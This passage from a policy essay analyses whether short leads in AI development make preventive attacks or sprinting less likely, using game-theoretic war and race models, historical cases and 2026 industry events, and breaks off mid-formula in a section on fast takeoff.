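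A commitment problem can cause preventive war when one state is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise that it won't use its future strength to demand more, but both sides know it will have every reason to do so once it is strong. On Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". It can have this fear without expecting an invasion or thinking its rival wicked, since any state in the rival's position would be tempted to demand more.

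Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia's army was growing. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have promised restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks the fear of a stronger Russia combined with other causes to make war more likely.

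Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces the logic to a short condition. Let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning a war, and *d* the fraction of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. A declining state that cares enough about the future will fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war costs.

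### A permanent shift and a six-month one

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 units a month for the next ten years. Either can start a war, and the winner takes everything, but the war destroys 10% of the benefits. Today each has a 50% chance of winning. Next month one of them will acquire a powerful AI system, which will raise its chance to 80%.

If the declining state attacks today, it can expect 0.5 × 90 = 45 units a month, or 5,400 over the 120 months. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the full 100 units this month. From next month, the rival could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 units a month from a war, so it will accept no less than that, leaving the declining state at most 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 119 × 28 = 3,432 units, so the declining state attacks.

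An even split would have given each state 6,000, and both would have preferred that to a war. They could not agree on it because the rising state could not bind itself not to ask for 72 once it was able to.

Suppose the follower acquires the same AI six months later, and the odds return to 50%. From then on, the leader could expect only 45 from a war, so the follower can keep up to 55.

| How long the shift lasts | Attack today | Wait (best case) |
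|---|---|---|
| Permanently | 5,400 | 3,432 |
| Six months | 5,400 | 6,483 |

Waiting is now better, and would be even if the rival took everything during its six months of superiority. With these invented numbers, an attack would make sense only if the lead lasted more than 46 months.

The amount a war would destroy matters as much as the length of the lead. By Powell's condition, a permanent rise of 30 percentage points justifies a war only if the war destroys less than about 23% of the benefits. Even if the rival were certain to win from next month, a war that destroyed more than a third of the benefits would not be worth fighting. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, while a successful cyberattack on a data centre might do the attacker very little harm. Under the logic of preventive war, nuclear powers therefore have more reason to choose sabotage than open war, although sabotage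 can escalate.

A short lead also makes promises of restraint easier to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They argue that this is difficult because the gains from breaking the promise could far outweigh the usual penalties, such as a damaged reputation, and because the officials who made it might leave office or change their minds once dominance was within reach. But they add that a rival expecting to catch up needs the promise to hold only until the balance changes again.

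Diffusion may even replace the promise. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In earlier centuries of European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as compensation. A leader in AI whose capabilities leak within months compensates its rivals in a similar way, even if it doesn't want to.

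### What an attack would leave standing

Diffusion also makes an attack less effective. Suppose China sabotaged one American laboratory and set it back by a year. The leading American laboratories were weeks apart in early 2026, so the United States as a whole might lose only a few weeks. To delay the whole country by a year, China would have to sabotage several laboratories at about the same time, which would be harder to deny and more likely to start a war.

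An attack cannot remove knowledge that has already spread, such as published methods and downloaded models, and researchers who survive can start again elsewhere. The attacker would probably have to repeat the operation every time the target recovered.

Chips and power stations are easier to destroy than knowledge. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the computing power behind frontier AI is concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to sabotage. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.) Delaney thinks that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage enough electronics to set American AI back by years. A country that had lost most of its chips would still know how to build a frontier model but could not train one. Diffusion of ideas therefore protects a programme well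 against attacks on one laboratory, but poorly against attacks on computing power across the country.

An attack on the leader would also cut off a follower's supply of models to distil and ideas to copy. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. An attack might then look "counterproductive" to Beijing, and spying on American research would be the priority. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, in which case they would have less to fear from it.

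Mueller raises this as a possibility, not a finding about Chinese policy. The distillation campaigns fit it, though they would also make sense for a country that planned to attack later. The idea applies only to states that can follow. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia cannot otherwise compete. And China's shortage of chips might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

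### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash study the question most directly, working through three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to war. RAND later published a revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

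Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables on which the RAND version rests:

1. the character of the expected shift in the balance of power;
2. how well the various kinds of preventive action would work;
3. what they would cost;
4. how far leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable.

Short leads make the shift in power briefer, and the fast diffusion that keeps leads short makes an attack less useful. Short leads don't increase the harm an attacker should expect, which depends mainly on the other side's ability to retaliate, including with nuclear weapons. They also don't make governments less hostile. If Washington and Beijing came to believe that war over Taiwan was certain within the year, even a six-month disadvantage could look unacceptable.

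The RAND version finds the risk of a preventive attack highest when leaders think AGI will transform their economies and give its owner a decisive edge in war, above all if they also think the changes will come fast and the benefits of being first will last. Short leads remove the lasting benefit, but the changes can still come fast. The study also treats slow adoption of AI by a country's own economy and army as stabilizing, because it gives rivals time to respond. Slow adoption within a country differs from slow diffusion between countries, since an army could take years to adopt a technology that its rival copied in weeks.

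The conclusion that the probability is low is an informed judgement, because there are no past wars over AGI from which to estimate it. It also dates from 2025, before models could break into AISI's hardest simulated network for a few hundred dollars. Cheap cyberattacks make limited sabotage more attractive, even if they hardly change the odds of open war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same theory to superintelligence and is more pessimistic. Using Fearon's two causes of war, it finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

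### What leaders believe

A government decides whether to attack based on how large it thinks its rival's lead is and what it thinks the rival could do with that lead. Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the actual speed of progress towards AGI and the actual consequences of reaching it than on what decision-makers believe about them. A president who wrongly believed that a six-month lead would be decisive might order an attack that a better-informed president would reject.

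RAND has some evidence of how such beliefs affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which a mock National Security Advisor led a simulated meeting to advise the US president. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help.

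Participants disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and this influenced their recommendations. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that helped American AI but risked destabilising relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

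The exercises were only discussions, and participants' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. An "aggressive response" could also mean something well short of an attack. Still, the exercises partly support the argument from short leads, since people who saw less to gain from being first were less willing to take risks for it. But experienced people given the same facts disagreed about whether the lead would matter, which is a weakness in the argument.

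Clark concludes from the RAND study that if war is more likely when leaders believe in very powerful AI, telling them how powerful it may become could itself be dangerous. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its army, particularly when the rival is insecure. But he admits that AI companies get more attention than the government on this subject and have good commercial reasons to make large claims.

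### The leader's temptation

The example of the six-month lead covered only how the state with the AI system would use its temporary strength to bargain. But that state might also attack, because it is a declining state too and knows that its 80% chance of victory will soon fall back to 50%.

If the leader attacks as soon as it has the system, it can expect 72 units a month for the remaining 119 months, or 8,568. If it stays at peace, it can expect at most 100 units a month for six months and 55 a month after that, or 6,815, so attacking is better. The follower foresees this and expects to fight next month with a 20% chance of winning, which makes waiting worth only 100 + 119 × 18 = 2,242. It could expect 5,400 from attacking today, so in this version the short lead causes a war, although it had seemed to prevent one.

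Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, analyse this temptation in general. In their model, one state has a new military technology, and its rival has some chance of acquiring it in each period. They show that a higher chance can make the leader more likely to attack. With slightly simplified notation, let *m* be the leader's chance of winning while it has a monopoly, *e* its chance once both have the technology, *c* the combined cost of war to both sides and *k* the leader's own share of that cost. Let λ be the follower's chance of catching up each month and *w* the weight the leader gives to the future. The leader attacks if

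λw(m − e − c) > 1 − m + k

The left side is the lasting benefit of stopping the rival, which grows as the rival becomes more likely to catch up. The right side is what the leader gives up today by fighting instead of peacefully taking everything on offer.

Suppose *m* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5 as before, war costs each side 0.05 a month, and the leader discounts the future by 1% a month, which makes *w* equal to 99. The leader then attacks if its rival has more than about a 1.3% chance of catching up each month, which means an average wait of less than six and a half years. A follower that needs six months on average to catch up has a monthly chance of about 17%, so leads as short as those in AI are far inside the range where the leader attacks. But if the combined cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a month, the left side falls to zero and the leader does not attack, however fast its rival is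 catching up.

Bas and Coe's clearest historical case is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes on the northern coast obtained guns from European traders and began raiding tribes to the south that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked partly because they knew the traders would soon reach other tribes. The case does not isolate this preventive motive, because the tribes also had older rivalries and a temporary advantage gave them an opportunity for plunder. But it fits the model's prediction that a short lead is dangerous when the attacker expects to lose little, since tribes with muskets could kill from a distance and their opponents had no guns to return fire.

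The American atomic monopoly ended peacefully, although President Truman did consider an attack. In June 1946 he wrote a private note that included the words "drop one on Stalin". The United States was short of bombs, and there were political objections to a surprise attack. Bas and Coe add another possible reason for American restraint, which is that officials expected the monopoly to last until about 1953 and so saw no urgent need to act. On this account, they could put off a war until the Soviet Union was close to building a bomb, but the Soviet Union succeeded before they acted. Bas and Coe note that when the United States did decide to rearm, in 1950, it needed only two years. They concede that their model cannot show which explanation is right.

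If they are right, the comparison is worrying, because a leader in AI that expects its rival to catch up in months cannot comfortably postpone the decision for years. The state most tempted to attack would also be the one that already has the better system, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about preserving a monopoly.

Two practical limits reduce the leader's temptation to attack. The model assumes that the leader can win a decisive war before its rival catches up, but six months is too short for most ways of turning AI into military power. It also assumes that the gains from victory outweigh the losses from war, which nuclear weapons make very unlikely between the United States and China. A smaller operation, such as wiping the follower's servers or disabling its data centres, avoids both limits. Bas and Coe say that states would choose such limited attacks for the same reasons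 as war, if the gains outweighed the losses, but might have to repeat them. They probably would have to repeat them against a follower that has many laboratories and can download open models.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Short leads are also hard to measure. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 ranged from less than two months to eight months, and none included unreleased models. When the lead is only two months, an error of three months can change which side a government thinks is ahead.

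Fearon's other cause of war, private information, applies here. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence, but it couldn't correct the Russian view. Russia would not have believed an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Similarly, a government could show its rival an AI laboratory's unreleased model to prove that an attack would be foolish, but the demonstration would also help the rival copy it.

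In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. This is a serious objection to the idea that near parity is automatically safe. But mistakes about a small lead are dangerous mainly if a small lead can be decisive. If each side expects to match the other's capabilities within a few months, a government that wrongly thinks it is two months behind has little reason to risk a war over the gap.

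Secrecy can also make an attack less likely. In Bas and Coe's model, a leader that can see its rival's progress perfectly knows exactly when its monopoly is about to end, and is most tempted to attack then. A leader that sees nothing knows only that its monopoly could end in any of many months, so attacking never seems especially urgent. This is one reason the Soviet Union gained from hiding its bomb project. The effect is weaker for AI, because capability spreads in many small steps and the leader's monopoly doesn't end on a single day.

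War can start before either side has the new technology. Bas and Coe find that this is more likely when both sides know what is coming, expect it to favour one of them, and fear that whoever gets it first will attack. They cite the Six-Day War of 1967, relying on a disputed historical argument that Israel struck partly because it feared an Egyptian attack on its nuclear programme. Most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly, so states that know nothing about the next one have little reason to fight over it. But states have had warning of AGI, because companies have been announcing it for years.

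### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

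Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability. In the example, the United States is ahead and China is threatening it, but the roles could be reversed.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

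Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole chain. The figures are Delaney's personal estimates, but they show where short leads matter. The first premise concerns a superintelligence that only one country has, and Delaney stresses that the gap in capability matters, not who crosses some line a week earlier. If China expects to follow closely, it may never face that situation and has no need to attack. If this reduced the second probability from 60% to 20%, the total would fall to about 8%.

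MAIM therefore works only if leads are decisive. A threat to bomb data centres is believable if the alternative is permanent subjection, but hardly believable if the alternative is six months of disadvantage. When leads are short, the threat is weak, though there is also less to deter. The dangerous case is disagreement about how long a lead will last. If China thought an American lead would become permanent and the United States thought it would soon disappear, the United States might dismiss a threat that China was ready to carry out.

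Delaney also notes that it is unclear when an attack becomes justified, since a laboratory can add chips and automate its research gradually, without any single event as clear as a missile launch. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, but Russia still has reason to be careful. However, a vague threat works best when both sides have time to test it with small steps, and a government that feared its rival would gain a permanent lead within months might start with larger ones.

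In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so an attack on data centres is no longer unthinkable. But that war was already under way, and the attacks did not aim to stop anyone from reaching AGI, so they give little evidence about whether a state would start a war for that purpose.

MAIM would also require a country to leave its own AI programme exposed. Delaney lists measures that would support MAIM, such as building data centres far from cities and forgoing the strongest protection against hackers, so that rivals could watch a project and sabotage it without killing many people. By contrast, the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study recommends dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for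 Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

If leads are short, the RAND approach looks better. It protects a follower from a leader that is tempted to strike before its advantage disappears, and neither government has to convince the other that it would start a war over a lead of a few months.

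## Do short leads make sprinting less worthwhile?

A sprint has far smaller downsides than a war, so a much smaller prize can justify it. Short leads shrink the prize. But when rivals are close, a small extra effort can also change who is ahead, which is a reason to push harder.

### Who pays for a discovery?

Economists call the benefit that one company's research brings to others a spillover. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that, on average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated that American companies' research earned society a return of 55% but earned the companies that paid for it only 21%.

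A follower gets a discovery later than the leader but spends less on it. Suppose a discovery costs 100 units to make and 65 to copy, and is worth 10 units a month. A follower that copies it within three and a half months does better than the leader. With a six-month delay, the leader does better unless copying costs less than 40. Distillation can make copying much cheaper, so followers in AI may often do better than leaders, as long as someone else is willing to go first.

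A leader that sprints also speeds up its followers. In the worked example based on Gan's diffusion model, doubling the leader's speed lengthened its lead only from six months to eight, because the follower had more to copy.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a smaller spillover in AI itself. If rivals' strategies stay the same, an improvement in a model is worth 17% more to society than to the company that makes it. This suggests that companies invest too little in better models. But the figure measures only economic value, so it doesn't show whether faster progress would be safe.

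### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern grants that the United States could reach AGI a year or two before China, and asks, "Then what?" That would show China that AGI was possible and give it an urgent reason to catch up. In the meantime, the United States could try to cripple Chinese AI by hacking, seek international approval for air strikes, share its AGI to placate China, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say which of these they have in mind and why a government would really do it, and does not accept a plan to ask the AGI for ideas as an answer.

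In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz finds that advocates of sprinting seldom explain how they would use a lead. One exception is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has proposed that a coalition of democracies use a lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Mateusz objects that the plan depends on cutting China off from chips and other essentials for long enough, although Chinese AI is already close behind.

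Gwern's question is a good one, but the lack of a public plan doesn't prove that a short lead is useless. A government could spend six months reading intercepted messages or planting backdoors in its rival's networks, and it would have good reason not to announce either. These uses might justify some extra spending, but they seem much less likely to justify a serious risk of losing control of the AI.

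### How race models treat the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, reduce the decision to four numbers. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If one country accelerates while the other develops more carefully, the careful one still has a chance *x* of arriving first, which is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. Accelerating also creates a danger that costs both countries *c*. A country can therefore expect:

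- 0.5A + 0.5B if both hold back;
- (1 − x)A + xB − c if it accelerates alone;
- xA + (1 − x)B − c if only its rival accelerates;
- 0.5A + 0.5B − c if both accelerate.

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

On the left, 0.5 − *x* is how much accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first, and *A* − *B* is how much coming first is worth. When the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would prefer that neither did. When the left side is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

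The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of a smaller prize. First place is worth 100, the danger counts as a loss of 10, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if second place is worth 20 | Payoff if second place is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 60 | 90 |
| Accelerate | Hold back | 66 | 84 |
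| Hold back | Accelerate | 34 | 76 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 80 |

A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 6 when second place is worth 20, but loses 6 when second place is worth 80. It breaks even when second place is worth 50, half as much as first.

However, a country still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates, with a payoff of 80 rather than 76. This holds whenever *A* is larger than *B*, however small the difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table gave the same result. In the RAND model, the reason is that both countries bear the full cost *c* once either accelerates, even if the careful one wins. Holding back alone therefore lowers a country's chance of coming first without making anyone safer. In this model, holding back would be the better choice regardless of what the rival does only if coming second were better than coming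 first. Abraham and colleagues list such a second-mover advantage among the possibilities that would change the game.

A different assumption about danger would also change this result. If the cost arose only when a country that had accelerated won, holding back would reduce the danger, because the careful country might win. Accelerating against a rival that accelerates would then be worthwhile only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) were larger than *xc*. With the numbers in the table, a country would do better to hold back even against an accelerating rival once second place was worth more than 85.

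Roussel and colleagues make this second assumption in their model of a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and wins has none. Pausing only slows a state down, so a state that pauses while an equally matched rival races still wins about 18% of the time under the paper's main settings.

Let *C* be the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Let *W* be the winner's advantage, *s* the chance that a racing state's victory is safe (0.85), and *q* the chance that a state loses if both make the same choice. The number *b* measures how much speed a state gains by cutting corners and is 1.5 under the main settings. A state then prefers to pause in two cases:

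- against a pausing rival, if C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1;
- against a racing rival, if C ≥ qsW(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | any | 1.0 |

If the winner takes everything, a state will pause against a racing rival only if losing control is almost nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the winner's advantage is only 0.2, losing control has to be only about as bad as a safe victory is good. Short leads can therefore persuade a state to pause even when its rival is racing, provided that its own restraint makes a disaster less likely. That condition seems to hold partly for AI. A careful developer might win and avoid a disaster, but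 it cannot protect itself from a reckless competitor that loses control.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, reaches a gloomier result. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible strengthens the incentive to compete. Short leads would weaken that extra incentive, but the two countries sabotage each other even without it. Repeated play makes the outcome worse in Root's model. It can help in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a country can threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival breaks an agreement. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's games when both sides face an accumulating danger, such as misuse or loss of control.

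### The trouble with a decisive prize

Someone who wants to sprint can reply that superintelligence would be a different kind of prize, large enough to justify the risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

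If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The developer could also lose control of the system, which would be a catastrophe because the system could defeat the world's strongest armies. Even if the developer kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

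If rivals can steal the leader's work by spying, they can keep up and the sprint gains little, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about speed fits with the argument from short leads. They think gradual gains would spread to other countries before the leader could pull far enough ahead to dominate them, so winning a slow race would bring little advantage. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid gains, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling each new system, so the winner might not be able to control what it had built.

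This doesn't rule out sprinting. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so an advocate of sprinting who thinks control will be easy can accept their assumptions and still want to race. Their argument also has to assume that the dangers outweigh the appeal of winning. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the coordination game in the RAND report. Each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but will race if it doesn't.

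### Why close rivals may race harder

A leader is most tempted to cut corners when its rival is close, because an extra month of progress can decide a race between laboratories a few weeks apart but hardly matters if one is two years ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the state is already far ahead, racing raises its chance only from 88% to 97%.

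Economists have found something similar in ordinary markets. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) found that innovation by British companies first rose with competition and then fell. They attribute the rise to companies that are level with each other and innovate to escape competition, and the fall to companies that are behind and see less profit in catching up when competition is fierce.

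In the moratorium model, by contrast, a state that falls further behind becomes more willing to gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this behaviour among 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race.

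The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, players took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. The fullest statistical analysis put the odds of an unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. The effect of position was less certain and lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis. The result fits the idea that people race partly because they hate to be behind, but volunteers risking their own winnings may behave differently from governments risking a shared catastrophe.

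A government might sprint for that reason alone, even if it did not want to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the state holds back. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

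But if a six-month lead is worth little, a six-month lag should do little harm. The fear of falling behind makes sense only if the lag might grow or something irreversible might happen during it. Stopping altogether would let the lag grow, because a rival that caught up could keep going. Slowing from a sprint to a steady pace wouldn't necessarily do so, because the state would keep learning from whoever was ahead. Short leads therefore give a state more reason to avoid sprinting than to stop altogether.

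#### A brief lead can still pay

Even a lead expected to be short brings in customers while it lasts. Abraham and colleagues account for this in a version of their model where each country earns interim returns every round until one reaches AGI. Suppose second place is worth 80, as in the last column of the payoff table, and each round has a 5% chance of producing AGI. Racing against a careful rival then becomes worthwhile again if racing alone brings in just 0.32 units more per round than mutual restraint, or about 0.3% of the value of reaching AGI first.

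In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies earn more as their own AI improves and less as their rival's does, with no finish line or final prize. Whether they race depends on the danger of moving faster than safety research. With one set of values used in the paper, lasting restraint is impossible if the effective disaster rate is below 0.5, and permanent racing is unstable if it is above 1. Between those rates, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. A race can therefore continue without any hope of a permanent lead, as long as progress raises earnings and the companies think the danger is small.

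*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the hurry comes from wanting to be first. It applies the capability scale from the diffusion model to three competing companies. If they race, they reach the top of the scale in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4%. Removing the contest for the commercial prize, but leaving their other reasons to hurry, closes more than 90% of the gap between those two chances. The contest's share is smaller if the other reasons are removed first, and averages 65% over the two orders.

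Those percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan doesn't measure how strongly companies respond to the prize. The model sets that response at whatever level makes racing companies devote half their computing power to research, so it attributes to the prize all the speed that the other motives don't explain. The result about diffusion is clearer. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. This holds only if leads are zero, because with a delay of even a few months, a company can still win customers by being first.

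### How companies behaved in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. On 29 September, the chip maker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI, so Gan expects it to have no effect on the race. By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

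This seems to count against the idea that short leads discourage sprinting, but commercial motives can explain much of it. Neon, the fourth of Google's models, ranked only third overall, but it wrote code about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task. A cheaper model in third place would help a company keep its customers, but has no obvious use for a company hoping to dominate the world.

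Frontier models also lose customers quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that competition from other products alone would leave a frontier model with about 8% of its original market share after its first year, with newer rivals accounting for four fifths of the loss. When a product goes out of date that fast, its maker has to keep releasing new ones, so short leads may be a cause of the rapid releases.

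Commercial motives probably aren't the whole explanation. The American lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be much more than a temporary sales advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the leading companies as rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's future, and who therefore spend more on research than ordinary competition would justify.

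Companies' statements about national rivalry are weak evidence of their motives, because talk of a race also helps them in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Wang told the new president that America "must win the AI war". Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, cited the danger of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation.

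How a company uses its best model would be better evidence. A company that mainly wanted sales would release the model quickly, while one that hoped for a lasting lead might keep it for its own research. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public in the spring, but safety concerns could also explain that. It would help to know what share of its computing power a company uses for research rather than for customers, but outsiders can't measure this reliably.

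Release dates are even weaker evidence of what a state would do. When Google overtakes Anthropic, Google may gain customers, but the United States gains little on China. A government could consider that contest unimportant and still sprint if it thought a foreign rival might gain a permanent lead.

Anthropic argues that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company could have reason to say this in either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both it would prefer a general slowdown to a general race. In a coordination game it would gladly hold back if the others did, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still be tempted to cheat once the others had slowed down.

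## Could a fast takeoff make a brief lead permanent?

A six-month lead could become far more valuable than usual if the leading laboratory builds an AI that does AI research as well as its own staff. The laboratory can then put thousands of copies to work on the next model, which will be an even better researcher. Suppose this speeds up research tenfold. In the six months before its rival reaches the same milestone, the leader will make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

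The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that if the takeoff lasts only days, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts, but if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. He thought a takeoff of months or years could go either way. Most people now argue about this middle case, because the leads between projects also last months.

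Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough in a rapid takeoff.

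A tenfold speed-up would turn a six-month lead into the equivalent of five years. Turning it into 20 or 30 years would require research to run 40 to 60 times as fast. Five years of progress in AI research would also help an army less than five years of new weapons, since factories would not speed up as much as software. Still, Arbel and Tokson's evidence about four-month leads comes from a time when people did nearly all the research, so it may be a poor guide to a time when AI does.

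### When does the loop speed up?

Better AI adds research labour, but each discovery tends to be harder than the last because researchers make the easy ones first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examine which effect would be stronger if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same.

The answer depends on the returns to software research, *r*. This is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but the AI researchers are now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

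2^(1/r)/2

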